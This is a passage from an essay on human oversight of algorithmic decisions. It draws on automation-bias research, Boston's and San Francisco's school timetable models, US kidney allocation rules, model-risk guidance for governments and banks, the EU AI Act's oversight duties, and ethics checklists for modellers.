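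Explaining each recommendation can reduce blind trust by helping people find mistakes, but it can also make mistakes more convincing. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with people who judged product reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Warnings and training have a poor record too. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on automation in 2010 and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with advice from the language model GPT-4o. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice in which the researchers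 had planted errors on three cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have prevented some errors, but it didn't prevent them all. Newer language models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, so doctors receive fewer bad recommendations. But the remaining ones are no easier to spot, and long runs of good advice may make doctors less alert.

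People are less likely to follow wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrate with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to choose before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it than when it simply appeared with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to remove those designs.

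Deciding first can also lead people to ignore good advice. All the participants who guessed the stranger's weight had committed to a figure beforehand, which may be one reason they moved less than halfway towards the right answer. Deciding first is also impractical for a plan with thousands of variables. Nobody at Zalando could set 650,000 prices by hand before looking at the model's, although a manager could do it for a small random sample.

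Many governments require a person to review an algorithm's recommendations as a safeguard. Ben Green, a public policy researcher, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people miss errors and override good advice. The reviewer's presence may make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift blame for its mistakes onto the reviewer. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

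His criticism applies to reviewers who have not been shown to be effective. It doesn't mean that removing them would be safer, but it does shift the burden of proof to agencies, which should have to show that their reviewers catch errors. An agency could test this by planting known errors in the cases it sends to reviewers, as the researchers in Pakistan did, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

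Distrust needs a different remedy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small adjustments is useful when the algorithm is better than the person, because they can't do much damage. But it could also help an organisation win acceptance for a bad plan. If the bus company let councillors move one or two hours between districts, the councillors might feel in control of a timetable whose objective they had never discussed.

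Another approach is to design recommendations around how people respond to them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, observe that designers usually concentrate on predicting outcomes and do not model how a recommendation changes the decision. An algorithm might do more good by making no recommendation when a person would decide well alone. Alibaba's new packing algorithm similarly took account of what packers would actually do.

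### When a person adds something

A reviewer can catch most of a model's errors and still make matters worse. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils. If all errors are equally bad, the reviewer helps only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of those but wrongly changes 10 per cent of the other 900 removes 60 errors and adds 90. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place does twice as much harm as changing a right one, the reviewer does more good than harm, because the 60 corrections count as 120. As with Rudner's drug and belt buckles, whether the reviewer helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

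To beat this threshold, reviewers need information that the model lacks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better. The car-parts merchants fit this pattern, since they improved on the tool only for growing products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, but could do harm when they were under pressure from others or their incentives conflicted with the company's.

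People also need feedback to learn when to trust their own knowledge over the model's recommendation. A manager who lowers the price of a coat sees how many coats sell, but not how many would have sold at the model's price. Zalando could find out because it blocked some overrides at random. Any organisation that makes enough small, reversible decisions could do the same and show its staff which kinds of override tend to help. It would have to measure more than the model's objective, or the feedback would teach staff to ignore whatever the objective omits.

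Lack of time can turn a review into a formality. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green telling the *Financial Times* that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. At Zalando, a second group of managers must approve each country's price changes, but they do so in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only the overall level of discount. Spending ten seconds on each of the roughly 39,000 products in an average category there would take 108 hours, so a serious review has to concentrate on a small number of cases.

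Finally, reviewers need the authority to act on what they find. Zalando's category managers can lower a price but can't raise one, so a manager who thinks the model's price for a coat is too low can't correct it. Alibaba's packers could choose a larger box, but they couldn't change the algorithm to account for their effort. The researchers had to do that, after noticing how often the packers disobeyed.

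## Who should choose the objective, and who may overrule the model?

In many organisations, as in Alibaba's warehouses, staff may depart from a model's individual recommendations, but someone they never meet chooses its objective.

One view is that officials should choose the objective, with advice from experts, because voters can remove officials who choose badly. But officials usually approve aims in words, such as "equity" and "efficiency". The effects on particular people appear only after a modeller has turned those words into a formula and run the model, so officials can authorise a plan without really having chosen it.

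Another view is that the people who will live with the plan should help choose the objective. They know things that officials and modellers don't, for instance that nobody wants a bus at eleven at night. However, the people who come to meetings are rarely a fair sample, and a majority can back an objective that sacrifices everyone else's interests.

Modellers could also choose the objective themselves and publish their reasons. This is quick, and they often choose it already, though without publishing their reasons. But nobody elected them, and explaining why the poor district gets only 20 hours of bus service doesn't give its passengers any more.

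### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public schools started at around 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. A 1990 policy was meant to rotate the times among schools every five years, but nobody enforced it. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that young children started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. The three researchers, then at MIT, had built the model that the city used to draw up a new timetable.

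The district wanted more teenagers to start school after 8 a.m., because early starts reduce their sleep, and fewer young children to go home after 4 p.m. It also wanted to protect special education, spend less on buses and distribute the good start times fairly. According to The Regulatory Review, officials told the school committee that these goals had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

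| | Old timetable | New timetable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secondary students starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary students leaving after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8 and 9 a.m. | 39% | about 54% |

The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that about 54 per cent of students in each of the other large racial groups would also have had the popular 8-to-9 slot.

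The losses were concentrated in certain schools. The plan changed start times at 84 per cent of the city's 125 schools, and *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 17 elementary schools faced a shift of two hours or more. Some would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Their pupils would finish in the early afternoon, when many parents are at work. After-school care for two children at one centre already cost more than $700 a month.

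The school committee, whose members the mayor appoints, approved the policy unanimously on 6 December. After families saw the times for their own schools, more than 8,000 people signed a petition and parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". The district shelved the plan on 22 December, which left teenagers with their early starts and gave up a further saving of up to $15 million a year. It kept the same team's new bus routes, which had taken 50 buses off the road.

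Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article against the timetable. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he writes that he had second thoughts when the designers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, while about 15 per cent of families in the school system are white. He came to think that most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood what it was for.

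Some of the protest probably came from privileged families defending their advantages, but the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan. It argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so a school day that ends at 1:15 is harder for them to manage. The district had measured fairness by whether each racial group got the same share of good start times. That is an imperfect proxy for how well families would cope, because the same early finish is harder for a cleaner on a fixed shift than for a lawyer who can work from home.

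The designers' own paper is more hopeful. It reports that their method led to the first reform of school start times in thirty years, and that the district was reviewing the times at the request of parent groups. It describes the effect on bus costs as perhaps the greatest obstacle to changing school hours, and the method largely overcame that obstacle. With new start times, Boston could have managed with 450 buses, 15 per cent fewer than the best routes needed under the old times.

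The paper also shows why following parents' wishes would have been difficult. Most parents wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, parents at the same school disagreed, and even a slight improvement in overall satisfaction required many more buses. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to the district's survey, so an objective that maximised satisfaction of the reported preferences would have given extra weight to better-off families.

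Boston had tried parts of all three approaches. Officials set the goals and published them, and the consultation reached about 10,000 people. But people had discussed the goals in the abstract, and nobody could look up how each goal would affect a particular school. One parent, quoted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS Parent*, told the committee that "you can’t ask us what we want, then do what you want". Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive, an education news site, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". That is true, but the parents had also noticed that the timetable's objective gave little weight to how far a school's hours moved.

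City councillor Michelle Wu proposed that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. A modeller could have added that limit and reported how many extra buses it required and how many teenagers would have kept an early start. Goodman expects that more stability would have meant less equity. With those figures, families could have argued about that trade-off before the vote.

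### The second attempt

Two of the designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried again in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. This time they looked for timetables that were good enough rather than the best. They used a rougher estimate of bus costs, so the model produced a timetable in tens of seconds instead of the half-hour it took in Boston. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, officials ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to add their own requirements and saw the best remaining options.

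*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves over $5 million a year on buses. It calls this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States.

San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts for older students, and the schools had been teaching online, so families had no current routine to disrupt. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much the spreadsheet contributed. Its users were also mainly officials, so San Francisco is better evidence for giving decision-makers a model they can explore than for letting families decide. In an analysis from Georgia Tech, families rated their satisfaction with the new hours at 3.26 out of 5 on average. The average among African American families was 2.98, or slightly dissatisfied.

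People often discover their priorities by seeing a plan they dislike, which is a good reason to let them try out a model instead of asking for their priorities beforehand. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested this on a smaller version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools. Language models played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden scoring rule, and asked an AI assistant for a timetable. The assistant found the best timetable for them 17 per cent of the time after a single exchange and 65 per cent after a conversation. Real parents don't have a fixed scoring rule, so the experiment can't show that they would end up satisfied, but it suggests that a survey before the modelling will miss a lot.

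### Ten years to share out kidneys

American transplant officials took much longer over a harder question. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) is a discussion in which the scholar David Robinson, who wrote a book about the episode, summarises what happened. In February 2007 hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and living donors met near Dallas airport to consider a new rule for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The rule would have maximised the years of life gained from transplants, much like the British liver score but without the five-year cap, so it favoured younger patients.

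The organisers showed a graph of who would gain and lose under the new rule. People in their twenties would receive 23 per cent of the kidneys instead of 7 per cent, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting that this was unfair. He said he had delayed needing a transplant by looking after himself for decades, and the new rule would punish him for it.

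The officials dropped the proposal after many such objections. Their next one would have given the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, and matched the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government argued that this plan broke the Age Discrimination Act. The compromise that took effect in December 2014 kept the rule for the best fifth and relied mainly on waiting time for the other kidneys.

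It also changed the start of waiting time to the day a patient begins dialysis, even if they join the list years later. Previously, waiting time started when a doctor put the patient on the list, which favoured people with good access to care. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that in the first ten months, transplant rates rose by 19 per cent for Black patients and 13 per cent for Hispanic patients. The lasting effect is probably smaller, because everyone who had spent years on dialysis before joining the list moved up at once.

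Participation changed the objective itself. Under the first proposal, a year of life counted equally whoever received it. The final rules dropped this principle to preserve older patients' chances. Robinson had expected public input to measure what people already thought, but found that participants changed one another's minds about what was fair.

Simulations published with the 2012 proposal forecast that the new rules would add about 8,400 years of life annually from the same supply of kidneys. On that forecast, if officials could have introduced the rules three years earlier, patients would have gained some 25,000 more years. During the delay, patients whose doctors had listed them late also remained in the wrong place in the queue. The forecast may have been too favourable, though. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* raises the possibility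 that middle-aged recipients have borne a disproportionate share of extra deaths since the change.

The decade of debate also left out geography, one of the largest sources of inequality. Waiting times could differ twentyfold between the territories used to distribute organs, but before the debate began, officials had already decided not to address geography, according to a presentation from Optum Health Education. People argued about age because the proposed formula included it, and the map was not up for discussion. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the boundaries. Robinson observes that a court then took a few days to settle questions that the public process had never reached. Officials later replaced the territories with circles around each donor's hospital.

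Even a well-run consultation doesn't settle how much its result should count. In *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, Bunnik finds limited evidence about what the public wants from allocation rules, and no clear account of what role those preferences should play. If most people would rather give livers to non-drinkers, it doesn't follow that the rules should favour non-drinkers. Laws against discrimination serve partly to protect people from popular objectives, and in this case one of them blocked a proposal that some patients would have preferred.

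The two American cases suggest a division of labour between officials and modellers. Officials should make the final choice, because somebody has to be answerable for it and able to enforce it, but the people affected should first see what each serious option would do to them, as happened in Dallas but not in Boston. Modellers should produce those forecasts and publish what all the options have in common, because an omission like the kidney map is likely to be found there. This takes money as well as goodwill. Robinson points out that the kidney debate depended on plain-language summaries, graphs and annual audits by a separate body, and that asking patients to attend meetings burdens people who are already ill.

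### Appeals and exceptions

An appeal is usually a check on whether someone applied the rule correctly to one person. Grawe's complaint was different, because the proposed rule would have treated him as its designers intended. The appeals process that reviewers proposed for British liver patients could correct a wrong blood test result, but a panel that must follow the score can't help a 30-year-old whom the score ranks low by design. People therefore also need a way to challenge the objective.

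Goodman suggests that cities should ask suppliers for a tool that shows how a change for one school or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. Such a tool would make appeals fairer, because an exception for one person in a timetable or waiting list usually leaves someone else worse off. Bertsimas and his co-authors warn that when districts adjust school hours piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most. An organisation could reduce this danger by recording every appeal, publishing who won, and reviewing the objective if the same complaint recurs.

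Professionals can overrule a ranking without any appeal. American organ agencies sometimes offer a kidney to someone other than the next patient on the list, often because they fear the organ will go to waste. Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* objects that these decisions mostly reflect the preferences of doctors and transplant centres, and that patients may never learn that someone declined or redirected an organ on their behalf. Avoiding waste is a good reason to depart from the list, but outsiders can't judge whether it was the reason if the agency doesn't tell the patients it skipped.

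### Duties to question a model

In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over the West Coast main line from Virgin Trains. Virgin went to court, and in October the department cancelled the competition because it had found serious errors in its own work. Bidders had to guarantee a loan in case their forecasts were too optimistic. Officials had calculated the size of these loans with a model built for another purpose, and had confused figures that excluded inflation with figures that included it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

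The government asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review the models that departments relied on. In 2013 he reported that more than 500 of them could do serious damage if they failed, and recommended that each have a named senior owner. The Aqua Book, the government's 2015 guide to sound analysis, makes a commissioner responsible for explaining what the analysis is for, an analyst for doing the work and reporting its uncertainty, and an assurer, who must not be the analyst, for checking it. A later revision adds an approver, who confirms that the checking was adequate.

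Under these rules, somebody should have asked whether the loan model suited its new use. There is little evidence that the rules work. The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that departments had improved their checking but still did too little to analyse uncertainty. No one has measured whether expensive errors have become rarer.

American bank regulators had issued their own guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. It centred on "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by objective, informed people who have the competence to find faults, an incentive to look for them, and enough influence to get the model changed. This standard requires more than a second person's approval. In January 2012, JPMorgan's internal reviewers approved a new risk model for a portfolio of credit derivatives. One of its spreadsheets divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of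 their average, which halved the result. The new model made the portfolio look about half as risky, and the bank went on to lose some $6 billion on the portfolio. The case shows that a bank can have reviewers without having effective challenge. It doesn't prove the guidance useless, because banks don't publish the errors that their reviewers catch.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. Independent challenge is still a theme, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the new text. But the guidance is softer and narrower than before. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, says that the guidance is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and that banks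 will not face supervisory criticism for not complying. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on which the regulators plan to consult separately. They withdrew other documents too, including the handbook on model risk for bank examiners, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

A rule that fits each bank's risks may well produce better reviews than one that makes every small bank validate every model each year. But effective challenge depends on influence, and reviewers have less influence if their managers know that the regulator won't criticise the bank for ignoring its reviewers.

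Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design each system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, disregard its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting package sets the dates at 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties have no enforcement record yet, and the experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt that a competent person who can stop the system will catch most errors.

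Many optimisation models will fall outside the article. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some systems that only speed up or improve traditional mathematical optimisation. The bus operator's two-variable model would almost certainly fall outside the Act, although it determines whether people can get to work.

### Questions for modellers

Several groups have written procedures that modellers can use without waiting for a regulator. The Values in Modelling framework starts with identifying the ethical issues and relevant perspectives, moves to deliberation about the decisions that are still open, and ends with a report and an evaluation. Its main strength is that deliberation is a separate stage, which gives people outside the modelling team specific decisions to make.

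In *Applying an ethical lens for more responsible modelling practice*, Szetey, Ward and colleagues (2025), a group centred on Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, examined six of their own modelling projects. They began with three familiar standards, that a model should be credible, legitimate and relevant to its users' needs, and added "for whom?" to each. They also placed the people involved on a grid by their interest in the result and their influence over it. In the bus example, the poor district's passengers would have high interest and low influence. The group then drew up 11 ethical dimensions with example questions.

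The most detailed of the three is in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* by the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo (2026), which follows a project through ten "pillars", from deciding whether to start it to planning for an emergency. The fifth pillar covers the choice of objectives and constraints. The table applies shortened versions of some of Chiodo's questions to the bus company's plan of 80 hours in the suburbs and 20 in the poor district.

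| Question | What the bus operator would find |
| --- | --- |
| Who is paying for the work, and who wins and loses? | The company is paying, and its owners keep £30 for each hour that stays in the suburbs. |
| Did anyone consider an approach without mathematics? | No. Asking passengers where they need to go might have led to the bookable minibus. |
| Did anyone simplify the problem just to make the mathematics neat? | Yes. Every hour counts the same, so a late-night bus satisfies the contract as well as one at 8 a.m. |
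| Could a claim of mathematical proof mislead people? | Yes. The plan is provably the most profitable one the contract allows, but a timetable marked "optimal" doesn't mention profit. |
| Could the plan change the data that the next plan uses? | Yes. If the 20 hours come at useless times, fewer people will ride, and the district will look even less worth serving. |
| Can the people affected report a problem, and can someone act on it? | Passengers can complain to the driver, who can't change the timetable. |

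The feedback loop is the most useful discovery, because the model treats the poor district's earnings of £20 an hour as fixed when they may partly result from the last timetable. None of the questions determines how many hours the district should get, but several suggest changes the company could make next week, such as requiring half of the 20 hours to fall at commuting times.

### When the checklist becomes a ritual

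People can answer questions like these without thinking, and are more tempted to when there are more of them. Chiodo is sceptical of oaths for a similar reason, noting that an ethical oath for operations researchers proposed in 2002 had only 75 signatories by 2009. Doctors' oaths are backed by training, licensing and disciplinary bodies, and most mathematicians have none of these. Chiodo would therefore start with courses, codes of ethics and a complaints procedure, and introduce an oath last.

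Surgery provides better evidence on checklists than modelling does. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after operations fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical safety checklist. Hospitals in Ontario later had to adopt such checklists and reported that they nearly always used them. Urbach and colleagues found that deaths at 101 of these hospitals went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, so they had less to gain. But one would also expect this result if staff in the first group had wanted the checklist and staff in Ontario were completing it only because they had to.

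No comparable trial exists for ethical checklists in modelling, so nobody knows how often they prevent harm. They are more likely to help if a wrong answer has consequences. Someone outside the project should read the answers and have the power to delay the project. The organisation should publish the answers, so that a bus passenger can dispute the claim that every hour is equally useful. Managers can also count how often teams answer yes to the question in Chiodo's first pillar, whether the work should go ahead at all. If the answer has been yes, with no changes, for fifty projects in a row, the organisation should suspect that teams aren't seriously considering the question.
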